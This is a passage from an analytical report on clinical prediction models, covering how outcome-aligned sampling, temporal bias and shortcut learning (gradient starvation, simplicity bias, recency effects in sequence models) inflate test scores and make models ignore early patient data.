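Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, had already run that kind of test on a different problem. They used MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database from the previous section, with 58,976 intensive-care admissions. One task was to predict death in hospital for 49,909 adult admissions, 5,244 of which ended in death. The other was to predict whether a blood test within the next 12 hours would show low potassium. Each snapshot summarised the preceding 12 hours in 1,222 features. They used a simple linear classifier and repeated every experiment on 100 random splits of the admissions.

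For the death task, the aligned scheme used one snapshot per stay, taken 24 hours before death or discharge, and the independent scheme used one taken 12 hours after admission. For the potassium task, the aligned scheme used a snapshot taken 12 hours before each test, and the independent scheme used one taken every 12 hours.

With aligned snapshots in both training and testing, the AUROC was 0.963 for death and 0.897 for potassium. When Sherman and colleagues tested the same models on outcome-independent snapshots, performance was significantly worse on both tasks. They attribute the higher aligned scores to an easier test set. A patient about to go home has much healthier measurements than a patient about to die, so a model that only has to tell these two apart will score very well.

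They then compared the two ways of training on the realistic, outcome-independent test:

| Task | Aligned training | Independent training |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Low potassium | 0.740 | 0.829 |

In the death prediction task, the 0.882 comes from a version in which the model makes a new prediction every 24 hours throughout the stay, so the 0.831 that Sherman and colleagues compare with it presumably does too. The 0.963 comes from the version with one prediction per stay. Subtracting 0.831 from 0.963 would therefore compare results from different versions of the task.

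In the repeated version, aligned sampling took snapshots every 24 hours, counting back from the end of the stay to its start, and the aligned test no longer inflated the model's score. The aligned model did slightly worse on it than on the realistic test, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Sherman and colleagues suspect that this is because the snapshots now covered the whole stay instead of just its last day. If so, most of the inflation comes from concentrating on the end, and counting back does much less harm when it reaches admission. However, aligned training still lowered the score on the realistic test by about 0.05, and Sherman and colleagues don't explain why.

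I would put less weight on the potassium result. The aligned training set had 644,371 snapshots and the independent one had 2,831,268, so the difference in size may explain some of the gap. Sherman and colleagues also carried the latest earlier test result forward as the label when no new one was available. That result may already have been among the features, and only the independently trained model had a chance to learn to copy it. The 0.897 is also puzzling, because the AUROC was only 0.738 in a further experiment where the model made its prediction when the doctor ordered the test, 12 hours closer to the result than in the aligned scheme.

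Training only at the start of the stay causes a similar problem. A model trained on a single snapshot 12 hours after admission scored 0.821 when Sherman and colleagues used it repeatedly throughout the stay, compared with 0.882 for the model trained on snapshots from the whole stay. The early-only model had about a tenth as many training snapshots, so this gap, too, may partly reflect the amount of data.

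In the repeated scheme, a patient who stays for a month contributes far more snapshots than one who stays for three days. Sherman and colleagues therefore drew six random snapshots from each stay, with repeats where necessary. This cut the training set by roughly 40% but raised the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.900. Their test counted each patient once, so giving patients equal weight in training probably also made the training data more like the test data.

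### Temporal bias

Medical researchers were sampling backwards from outcomes long before they began training neural networks. In a case-control study, they start with people who have had the outcome (the cases), find similar people who haven't (the controls), and look back at the records of both. In a cohort study, they start from a date or event that anyone can identify at the time, such as 1 January or a first visit to a clinic, and follow people forward.

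Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, describe a problem with using the backward-looking design for prediction. A person who will fall ill gradually changes from looking like the controls to looking like the cases. *Temporal bias* arises when a study samples this transition unevenly, usually by concentrating on its end. It resembles selection bias, but concerns when researchers observe people rather than whom they observe.

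Their main experiment predicted childbirth from American insurance claims for 2015. They took 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and matched them by age and postcode with 30,000 women who did not give birth that year. The case-control version used one month of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions from three months before the birth, or before a matched date for the controls. The cohort version used the records from January for everyone. Yuan and colleagues trained and tested models in three combinations:

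- With case-control data in both training and testing, the models performed best.
- With case-control training and cohort testing, performance collapsed.
- With cohort data in both, performance was in between.

Three months before a birth, the claims contain many signs of pregnancy. In January, a woman who will give birth in November isn't pregnant yet, and her claims contain almost nothing to distinguish her from the controls. The case-control model had learned that women without such signs don't give birth. Much of the collapse came from women it wrongly classified as controls, and for births in October, November and December it made this mistake with high confidence. The cohort-trained model's predictions for these women were less certain, which is appropriate given how little information their records contain.

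Yuan and colleagues compared logistic regression with a recurrent neural network, which processes events in order. The network performed better when both training and testing used case-control data, but worse when they tested the same models on the January records. A developer relying on the usual case-control test would therefore have chosen the model that performed worse on those records.

Childbirth is an extreme example because the informative signs appear so abruptly. Most illnesses develop less suddenly, and the damage from temporal bias should be smaller when the features change less. A model that used only genes or date of birth would have no temporal bias, because these do not change.

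The same problem affects claims about how far ahead a model can predict. Suppose developers train a model to distinguish healthy controls from people who will have a heart attack in six months, then announce that it detects heart attacks six months in advance. If measurements are equally abnormal throughout the year before an attack, the model will also give the six-month warning to people who are ten months away. It could not learn the difference because its training data had no snapshots from ten months before an attack.

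In one of two further analyses of risk factors, Yuan and colleagues examined lipoprotein(a), a blood protein that a large international study had measured in patients at the time of their heart attack. They simulated how levels might have changed beforehand and recalculated the protein's association with heart attacks as if it had been measured at random earlier times. When the simulated levels changed gradually, the association shrank to between 17% and 64% of its reported size. It stayed close to the reported size only when levels jumped to their final value at the very beginning of the path to the heart attack. These results depend on simulated histories because nobody had measured the real ones. But in a separate set of 7,128 patients with repeated tests, levels varied a good deal within the same person. Depending on which reading was used for each heart-attack patient, the association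 ranged from 52% to 137% of its value with random readings.

The other analysis began with two conflicting studies of olive oil. A Spanish study of the previous year's consumption found that olive oil protected against heart attacks, while an Italian study covering two years found no such effect. Yuan and colleagues simulated both designs with records from almost 100,000 American nurses. Looking back one year reproduced the protective effect, but looking back two years gave a statistically significant result in only 41% of the simulated studies.

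### Whether better modelling can help

Yuan and colleagues write that temporal bias "cannot be solved methodologically", meaning that a more advanced algorithm can't make up for distorted data. Their recurrent network's failure is consistent with this, but two models on one dataset can't establish a claim this general.

The claim is convincing for the lipoprotein study. If researchers measured the protein only at the time of the heart attack, a slow rise over ten years and a spike on the last morning would produce the same data, so no algorithm could distinguish them.

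This doesn't hold for the childbirth data, at least not in the same sense, because the insurance database contained the January records all along. The cohort-trained models did better on the realistic test because Yuan and colleagues took a different month from the same database. They suggest looking back by a random length of time, provided that the longest look-back covers the whole change from healthy to ill, or drawing several windows from each person and weighting them by how common the outcome is. They also recommend fixed starting dates. These are all changes of method that need records from before the end of the sequence. If a hospital has stored whole sequences, its developers can resample them, as a later section describes. Resampling can't make uninformative records informative, which is why even the cohort-trained models did only moderately well on births late in the year.

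Aligned training doesn't always do worse on a realistic test. Fan, Azadnajafabad and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort Versus Nested Case-Control Design for Prediction Models of Rare Outcomes*, compared two cohort designs with five case-control designs for predicting cancers of the digestive system in younger adults. Only 0.12% to 0.17% of their cohorts developed these cancers within two years. They tested the models on later patients, sampled as they would be in use, and measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better. For a form of logistic regression, a cohort design was best, at 0.068. But for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the best design counted back from the diagnosis, and its score of 0.086 was the highest of all. The same kind of design was also best for a simple neural network, at 0.070.

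Fan and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with any rule that aligned sampling harms flexible models most. This may be because the signs of these cancers change slowly, so records from just before diagnosis resemble earlier ones more than they do for childbirth. However, the predicted probabilities were much too high because about 9% of the people in the matched training sets had cancer. Recalibrating the models corrected most of this error, but not all.

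### How the sampling scheme changes the score

*The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models* (Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues, 2021) describes sepsis models built from one dataset under four sampling schemes. The data came from 19,976 admissions to general wards at a Danish hospital, 6.25% of which involved sepsis. In the first scheme, called aligned, the snapshot came from exactly 12 hours before sepsis began, or from a random time for patients without it. In the second, the model predicted every six hours whether sepsis would begin within the next 12. The third was the same, but predictions started only once a patient had some sign of organ damage. In the fourth, the model made a prediction at each routine assessment of the patient's vital signs.

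The best AUROC was 0.906 for the aligned scheme and between 0.747 and 0.779 for the other three. The results for the individual algorithms are more revealing:

| Algorithm | 12 hours before onset | Every six hours | At staff assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.906 | 0.566 | 0.719 |
| Random forest | 0.860 | 0.612 | 0.742 |
| LightGBM | 0.815 | 0.624 | 0.774 |
| XGBoost | 0.777 | 0.756 | 0.779 |
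| Logistic regression | 0.752 | 0.703 | 0.735 |

The ranking in the aligned scheme is almost exactly reversed in the six-hourly one. Extra trees, another method based on decision trees, falls from first to last, scoring not far above chance, while XGBoost barely changes. Anyone who used the aligned scores to choose an algorithm for a model that runs every six hours would have picked the worst one.

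Lauritsen and colleagues trained a new model for each scheme, so the table doesn't show what happens when an aligned model moves to a realistic setting. Sepsis was also much rarer in some schemes, with one positive snapshot for every 15 negative ones in the aligned scheme and one for every 750 in the six-hourly scheme. Some algorithms may perform poorly with so few positives. But the aligned models also treated high blood oxygen levels as a sign of coming sepsis, which is medically backwards, and the models from the other schemes did not. Lauritsen and colleagues suspect that the sampling caused this but don't identify how.

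A study from Berlin keeps the model fixed and varies only the test. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) took a neural network trained on intensive-care data from Boston to predict, every hour, whether sepsis would begin within six hours. The researchers tested it on held-out Boston patients and on 40,132 stays in Berlin. Both the hospital and the sampling scheme affected the score, and the design makes it possible to look at them one at a time:

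| What changes | What stays the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, from Boston to Berlin | Hourly predictions | 0.84 to 0.67 |
| Scheme, from hourly predictions to one prediction six hours before onset | Berlin patients | 0.67 to 0.61 |
| Time of the snapshot for patients without sepsis, from near the end of the stay to a matched time | Boston patients, one prediction six hours before onset | Fall of 0.14 |

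The move to Berlin lowered the score more than the change of sampling scheme there did, so sampling accounts for only part of the drop from 0.84 to 0.61. Changing from hourly predictions to a single one slightly raised the score in Boston but lowered it in Berlin, so no standard correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

The last row of the table most cleanly isolates the effect of end-of-stay snapshots. Patients without sepsis have no onset to count back from, so researchers must choose a reference time for them. If they count back from the end of the stay, the data mostly show patients who are stable and about to leave. *Onset matching* instead pairs each patient without sepsis with one who had it, and uses the same number of hours since admission. In Boston, this change alone lowered the AUROC by 0.14 for single predictions and by 0.06 for hourly ones. In Berlin, it made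 little difference to either.

When the researchers scored each patient by the highest prediction of the stay, matching instead raised the AUROC, by 0.04 in Boston and 0.08 in Berlin. Matching shortens the period for patients without sepsis, so they have fewer chances of a high score. This supports the earlier suspicion that the Michigan evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model, which also used the highest score, made the model look somewhat worse than it was. Sherman and colleagues scored their repeated predictions in much the same way, but this matters less for their comparisons because they tested all the models the same way.

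Matching is now a common precaution, but it solves only part of the problem. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) predicts cardiac arrest in hospital from the clinical notes available six hours beforehand. It gives each patient without an arrest an imaginary one, with the time since admission drawn from the real cases, so a model can no longer guess the label from the length of the stay. But every positive example still comes from exactly six hours before an arrest, while a hospital that ran the model daily would mostly use it at other times.

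*Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (2025) avoids a fixed distance between the reference time and the event. It picks one reference time per stay and labels it positive if the event happens within a set number of hours afterwards. It also matches the positive and negative groups on time since admission.

The Berlin researchers prefer not to match when they evaluate hourly predictions because doctors monitor patients right up to discharge, so the easy hours before discharge belong in the test. I think they are right if the aim is to estimate the model's performance in daily use. A matched test is better for checking whether the model can distinguish between patients at the same stage of their stay, since a model that can't may still score high on an unmatched test.

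Differences between schemes are also hard to attribute to a single cause. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) notes that cutting records off earlier changes which patients remain and how common the outcome is among them. A lower score on the shortened records therefore doesn't directly measure how much the model relied on the part that was cut. The paper recommends comparing similar patients over similar periods where possible, and separately reporting the model's performance at the stage where people will use it.

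Stewart and colleagues chose that stage to fit the ward's routine. Their model uses data from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. to predict whether sepsis will begin in the next 24 hours, in time for the doctors' morning round. Because 6 a.m. is a fixed time, the developers can take training snapshots at exactly the times when the hospital will use the model. However, this sampling makes positive examples scarce. Between 14% and 39% of intensive-care patients develop sepsis at some point, depending on the region, but in their data it began on fewer than 2% of the days.

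## Why the trained model stops using earlier data

The final snapshots used to train a model often include earlier data. The chart of a patient who dies on Saturday contains Tuesday's blood results, and the developers may have turned them into features. Yet the model can still be useless when run on Wednesday. This can happen for at least three reasons, which need different remedies, so a case small enough to calculate exactly is a useful starting point.

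### A six-step example

Suppose each sequence has six steps and half the cases are positive. Each of the first five steps adds one bit to the record, such as whether that day's blood result was abnormal, and each bit matches the label with probability 0.6. Step 6 adds a flag that matches the label with probability 0.98. Among cases with the same label, the bits and the flag are independent of one another.

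Let $s_j$ be +1 if bit $j$ points to a positive label and −1 if it points to a negative one, and let $f$ be the same for the flag. If $p$ is the probability that a case is positive, the correct formula for a final snapshot is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.405\,(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5) + 3.89\,f$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds. Each weight on the right-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio of how often its feature is correct to how often it is wrong, so a bit gets log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 and the flag gets log(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. A logistic regression trained on enough final snapshots will learn these weights. The five bits together contribute at most 2.03, so they never outweigh the flag, and the model is correct 98% of the time, the same as the flag alone.

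Now suppose someone uses the model at step 5, when no case has a flag yet. In many databases, a flag that nobody has entered looks the same as a negative one, so $f$ is −1 for everybody. Even a case with five positive bits gets log-odds of 2.03 − 3.89 = −1.86, which is a probability of 0.134, and no case scores higher. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the model calls every case negative and its accuracy is 50%. A majority vote of the five bits would have been right 68.3% of the time. The average predicted risk is about 3%, although half of the cases are positive. (The confident false negatives in the childbirth study came about in much the same way.)

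### Three failures with the same symptom

In this version of the example, the model has kept everything it learned from the early data. Each bit still has its weight of 0.405, and the missing flag subtracts the same 3.89 from every case, so the ranking is unchanged. The AUROC at step 5 is 0.733, the best any model can do with these five bits. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.02 restores the accuracy to 68.3%. Coding a missing flag as 0 instead of −1 restores it too, and also corrects the probabilities. This failure, which we can call *misread absence*, affects only calibration and thresholds.

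A second failure, *slow learning*, arises during training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would reduce the error. For the weight on bit $j$, the size of the gradient is

$$g_j = \mathbb{E}\left[(1 - p_{\text{correct}})\; y\, s_j\right]$$

where $y$ is +1 or −1 for the label, $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. At the start, all weights are zero and $p_{\text{correct}}$ is 0.5. A bit agrees with the label 60% of the time and disagrees 40% of the time, so the average of $y\,s_j$ is 0.2 and the gradient is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Once the model has fitted the flag, $p_{\text{correct}}$ is 0.98 for 98% of cases and 0.02 for the rest. The average shortfall is then only 0.039, and if the bits still have no weight, the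 gradient on each is about 0.008. Learning from the early data has become about thirteen times slower.

In a plain logistic regression, this is only a delay. All six weights start to move together, and the weights on the bits get partway to 0.405 before the model has fitted the flag. Further training takes them the rest of the way. Even tiny weights rank the cases correctly as long as they are equal. The delay does more harm in a neural network that first has to construct the early feature from many raw measurements. It also does harm if developers stop training when accuracy levels off, because in this example the bits never raise accuracy above 98%.

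The third failure requires a small change to the example. Suppose the bits are related to the label only through the flag, which might be a doctor's decision based on the bits. The label agrees with the flag 98% of the time, whatever the bits were. If each bit agrees with the flag with probability 0.604, it still agrees with the label 60% of the time, and a majority vote at step 5 is still right 68.2% of the time. But once the flag is known, the bits contain no further information about the label (statisticians say that the flag *screens off* the bits), so even the best possible predictor on final snapshots gives them no weight. At step 5, it assigns every case a risk of 2%, and its AUROC is 0.5. Longer training, a larger model or more final snapshots won't help, because the model is already optimal for final snapshots. A flag that is always correct has the same effect, because the bits can't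 add any information once the flag is known.

Someone with labelled early snapshots can tell misread absence from the other two by comparing the model's AUROC at step 5 with that of a new model trained on step-5 snapshots. If the two match, the early information is still in the model. If the old model does worse, the next step is to check whether the bits predict the label among final snapshots with the same flag value. In the original example they do, with an AUROC of 0.733 within each group. When the flag screens off the bits, the AUROC within each group is 0.5. This second check needs a lot of data because it depends on the cases where the flag is wrong, and 1,000 final snapshots contain only about 20 of those.

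| Failure | Weight on each early bit | AUROC at step 5 | Do the bits predict the label among final snapshots with the same flag? | Remedy within the final-snapshot data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread absence | 0.405 | 0.733 | Yes | Recode the missing flag or move the threshold |
| Slow learning | Below 0.405 | Up to 0.733, lower if noise swamps the weights | Yes | Train for longer, or change the loss or optimiser |
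| Screening off | 0 | 0.5 | No | None while the flag is an input |

A real model can have more than one of these faults. For instance, with screening off, the model also treats the missing flag as negative, but moving the threshold no longer helps because every case has the same score.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for an effect in which a network learns a common feature first, and this slows its learning of a rarer one. In the paper's simplified setting, every example in a class has the common feature, and only a fraction also have the rarer one.

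Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Let $s_1$ be the strength of feature 1 in the training data, and let $z_2^*$ be the fully trained model's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d\left(s_1^2\right)} < 0$$

so that making feature 1 stronger makes the trained model respond less to feature 2. They proved that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features overlap in the training examples. The proof covers classification into two classes by extremely wide networks, whose output is approximately linear in their weights. It also assumes cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for classifiers and the one behind the gradients above.

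The definition concerns the finished model, although the name suggests gradients that shrink during training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026), which applies the idea to coarse patterns in images, notes that the 2020 paper did not explicitly show gradients shrinking from one iteration to the next. The six-step example does show this, with a fall from 0.10 to 0.008, but only for a much simpler model.

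An experiment with coloured digits resembles the example more closely. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, so a model using only shape could get at most 75% right. Colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training data, but only 10% of the time in the test data. An ordinary network got 23.7% of the test images right, while one trained on grey images got 73.0%.

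Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, a method called spectral decoupling, and test accuracy rose to 68.4%. On images that had only a colour and no digit, both the ordinary network and the new one scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule. The ordinary network was almost completely certain of its answers on these images, but the new one was not, so shape could change its answer when a digit was present. Limiting certainty helps because it leaves a larger gradient for learning from other features. In the six-step example, if a penalty held the flag's weight at 1 instead of 3.89, the gradient on an early bit would be about 0.056, seven times as large. However, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method with access to the test data, so the experiment shows what is possible rather than what a developer could expect in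 practice.

A chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow illustrates the problem. A network trained on the book can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and following the arrows is easier. On this view, the fault is failing to learn chess, and learning the arrows is harmless in itself. Likewise, when a model learns to rely on a palliative-care order, the harm comes from learning nothing from the days before it.

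Gradient starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature works equally well in training and in use, neglecting weaker features protects the model from fitting noise. Spectral decoupling cannot be expected to help when the final snapshot screens off the early data, because the best predictor on final snapshots then does not depend on the early data, with or without the penalty.

### Simple and easily available features

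Gradient starvation explains why fitting one feature slows the learning of others, but not which feature the network fits first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks fit the simplest feature first. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. The simplest kind of feature separates the classes at a single cut-off. In a more complex one, positive and negative examples alternate in five or seven bands.

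In their synthetic data, every feature could predict the label perfectly by itself, but the trained networks used only the simplest one. Shuffling the simple feature's values between examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex features had no effect, even in a test with 249 complex features and one simple one. Ordinary networks, image networks and gated recurrent networks all behaved this way. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was absent.

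When several features each predict the labels perfectly, a model loses no accuracy on the training distribution by using only one. Shah and colleagues also tested a case where it does lose accuracy. They added noise to the simple feature so that it could predict only 95% of the labels, and left the complex features perfect. The best predictor would have ignored the simple feature, but the networks still relied on it exclusively and got about 95% of the test cases right. Varying the learning rate, batch size and two other settings did not change this. Screening off can't explain the result, because the complex features contained the information that the simple one lacked. The result is an extreme form of slow learning, and longer training isn't guaranteed to fix it.

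A late flag is a very simple feature, whereas "creatinine has risen for three days while urine output fell" takes several steps to compute. But a late feature that is harder to extract may do less harm. In *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics*, Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained models on pairs of pictures, one above the other, in which either picture was enough to predict the label. They then tested the models with the top picture blanked out. Accuracy was 51%, roughly chance, when the top picture had been a handwritten digit and the bottom one was a piece of clothing, which is harder to classify. It was 99% when the top picture had been a photograph of a plane or a car, which is harder still. They conclude that a misleading feature becomes a shortcut only if it is easier to learn than the features that matter. By this reasoning, a coded order for palliative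 care is probably more dangerous than a hint of the same decision in a long free-text note, at least for a model that has to learn to read the notes from scratch.

Pretrained language models can learn to rely on cues in text very quickly. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) found that when these models were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they began relying on words such as "not" within the first few iterations.

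Simplicity is only one thing that makes a feature easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate *predictivity*, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from *availability*, how easily a model can extract it. They made a feature more available by increasing its scale in the input, which also represents repeating it, and less available by passing it through layers of random transformations. They then measured how much a trained model relied on the more available feature and subtracted how much the best possible classifier would rely on it.

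How easily a network could extract a feature (its availability) could matter more than how well the feature predicted the label (its predictivity). When a core feature was right 90% of the time and another was right 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale, networks relied too much on the second. Linear models showed almost none of this bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and more layers increased it. An image network also relied more on whichever of two coloured shapes covered more pixels.

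Subtracting the best classifier's reliance is also useful for late features. In the six-step example, the correct formula gives the flag nearly ten times the weight of a bit, so most of the model's reliance on the flag is not bias by this measure. Only the excess would count as bias, and it corresponds to slow learning. A model affected by screening off would have zero bias on final snapshots and still be useless at step 5. Late features in medicine also tend to come in groups, such as a palliative-care order, a do-not-resuscitate order and a diagnostic code. If repetition makes information more available, as it did in these experiments, a network may rely on the group more than it would on any one of them.

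### Whether the optimiser matters

Many of the earlier results came from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, in direct proportion to the gradients. Many developers now use other optimisers, such as Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. In 2020, Pezeshki and colleagues tried Adam on a small two-feature problem, and their network still ignored the weaker feature. For a different problem with certain synthetic data, however, *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent leads a two-layer network to use only one of two informative features, while a simplified version of Adam leads it to use both. In the paper's experiments, Adam also did better than SGD on several standard datasets with misleading features.

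It is too early to conclude that Adam is safer in general, because SGD could outperform it in experiments reported in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026). The paper studied Muon, a newer and faster optimiser that equalises the size of an update across different directions. In its theory, gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at once. The paper tested this on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position also identified the digit. When the pixel was faint, the digit's shape was the stronger feature, so SGD learned it first and produced the network that did better on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better. A late flag is usually a strong feature, so these results favour Muon over SGD for this report's problem, but none of these studies tested late features. Changing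 the optimiser also can't remove screening off, which is a property of the data.

Batch size matters more in theoretical work from the same year. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models the parts of a network as competing strategies and derives that training on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches favours features that are strictly correct. This is hard to reconcile with the noisy-feature experiment by Shah and colleagues, where no batch size they tried made the networks use the perfect features. The theoretical result may depend on assumptions that the data in that experiment don't meet, so small batches can't be relied on to prevent shortcut learning.

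A network can also learn a useful feature and later lose it. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained very small networks to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using images in which one coloured pixel perfectly indicated the answer. In many runs, accuracy on images without the pixel stayed close to accuracy on the training images for a long time and then fell. In other runs, the two diverged early or hadn't diverged by the end of training. The runs differed only in their random seed. These results don't fit an account in which the network always learns the shortcut first and then fails to learn other features. Possibly, because the pixel already gave the answer, training no longer preserved what the network had learned about shapes, which would be a case of screening off. But Monin mainly aimed to predict the fall, and the experiment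 doesn't establish its cause.

### Recent inputs in sequence models

A logistic regression receives step 1 and step 6 as two columns in a table, so it can use either one directly. A recurrent network instead carries a running summary forward from each step to the next. Tuesday's blood result can affect a prediction on Saturday only if the summary retains it through every later update, whereas Saturday's flag enters the summary just before the prediction.

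Emami, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Bias of Linear RNNs*, proved that distance slows learning in a simplified case, very wide recurrent networks with no nonlinear units. How far a given amount of training can change the network's response to an input from $j$ steps back depends on a factor $\rho_j$, which satisfies

$$\rho_j \leq \rho_{\max}\,\nu^{\,j-1}, \qquad \nu < 1$$

Here $\rho_{\max}$ is a constant and $\nu$ describes the spread of the network's random starting weights. The network is stable only if $\nu$ is below 1. If $\nu$ is 0.5, the limit for an input from six steps back is 1/32 of the limit for an input from one step back. The network therefore learns a long memory slowly, even though it can represent one.

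Distance from the output and a feature the model has already fitted can reinforce each other. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks to judge film reviews. These networks read each review in both directions and predicted from the two end states, so the words in the middle were farthest from the output. With 1,000 training reviews, the networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy while the gradient at the middle of a review was still only about a thousandth of that at the end. By then, little error was left to learn from. Networks that pooled information from every position did not have this problem, and the unpooled network's test accuracy was 13–14% lower than theirs.

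More recent work has found a strong preference for late inputs in some *state-space models*, which also carry a running summary but update it by a simpler rule. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that in many of these models, the influence of an input shrinks exponentially with its distance from the output. They also trained several models to classify small photographs presented as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, then replaced 32 pixels with noise:

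| Model | No noise | Noise in first 32 pixels | Noise in last 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba (state-space model) | 0.674 | 0.658 | 0.126 |
| H3 (state-space model) | 0.654 | 0.654 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.580 | 0.447 | 0.535 |

The numbers are accuracies, and guessing would give 10% in this ten-class task. Mamba fell almost to that level when the noise came at the end of the sequence, and hardly changed when it came at the start. Most of this difference presumably comes from the model, because the edge of a photograph where the sequence ends is unlikely to be so much more informative than the edge where it begins. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can access any earlier position directly, and it lost more accuracy when the noise came at the start.

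Some state-space models remember the beginning of a sequence well. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained an earlier type, S4, to remember lists of up to 256 numbers, and it recalled the first numbers best. An LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, remembered all positions equally well. The S4 result is compatible with exponential decay, because the decay can be very slow and Morita's task rewarded the models for remembering every item. Training on final snapshots with a late flag gives a model little reward for remembering earlier data.

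A preference for recent inputs can be useful. *Recency Biased Causal Attention for Time-series Forecasting* (2025) deliberately builds one into a transformer because recent measurements often matter most in a forecast. Shortcuts can also occur early in a sequence. In an experiment in *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024), a recurrent classifier at first relied on shortcuts in the early steps, and its reliance shifted towards the later steps as training continued. A preference for recent inputs can worsen the neglect of earlier data in some architectures, but it isn't necessary for that neglect, since the logistic regression in the six-step example fails without one.

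### One planted point in a time series

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, tested whether a small change to the training data could mislead a network trained on time series. They used 40 two-class datasets from a public archive, including recordings of heartbeats, motion sensors and household devices. In each dataset, they added a small spike at one fixed time point to every positive training example and left the negative training examples and the test set unchanged. They then trained a ResNet, a network that scans a series for local patterns.

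The spike clearly affected at least 24 of the 40 datasets. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%, about chance level. The spike changed only one of the 150 values in each series, leaving the other 149 as informative as before.

The spike was at the first time point, so it was not a late feature in the sense used here, and a preference for recent inputs can't explain the result. The test series resemble an early snapshot in that they all lack the telltale feature. A model that treats a missing spike as a sign of the negative class would call nearly every test series negative, which fits an accuracy of about 50%.

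That could be misread absence, with the rest of the model intact, but it could equally be one of the other two failures. The spike identified the positive class perfectly in training, so the other values added nothing and the network may never have learned from them. Ibarra and colleagues report accuracy and loss but not AUROC, which would show how well the models ranked the test series and help to distinguish these failures. If GunPoint's AUROC had stayed near its original value, moving the threshold would have repaired most of the damage. Up to 16 datasets escaped clear harm from a perfect cue, which also needs explaining. Perhaps the spike was harder to detect in some of them, or the real pattern was easier to learn, as the experiments by Murali and colleagues would suggest.

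### How reliable the cue is early in training

A less reliable cue should do less damage than a perfect one. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied cue reliability by laying a texture over photographs of ten kinds of object and changing how often the texture matched the object, from 10% (no better than chance) to 100%. "Early" in the title means early in training, not early in a sequence.

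One set of experiments kept existing image networks fixed and trained only a simple classifier on their output. The results below are averages over seven ways of representing the images, six from these networks and one from the raw pixels. A conflict image has a texture that points to the wrong object.

| How often the texture matched in training | Accuracy on images like the training set | Accuracy on conflict images | Accuracy with the texture removed |
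|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.579 | 0.569 | 0.659 |
| 50% | 0.840 | 0.508 | 0.657 |
| 75% | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.627 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.356 |

The last column most closely matches using a model before a late feature has appeared. When the texture was missing, accuracy barely fell if the texture had been right 75% of the time, but fell by nearly half if it had been perfect. This agrees with the six-step example, where the bits keep their full weight as long as the flag is sometimes wrong and the bits can help correct it. A developer might not notice this loss, because the ordinary test score in the first column rose to 1.000.

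Degrading the training images worked less well than making the cue less reliable. When Park and colleagues degraded the images but let the texture match the label every time, accuracy with the texture removed was only 0.129. For late features, this suggests that adding noise to a whole record will help little if the flag remains readable.

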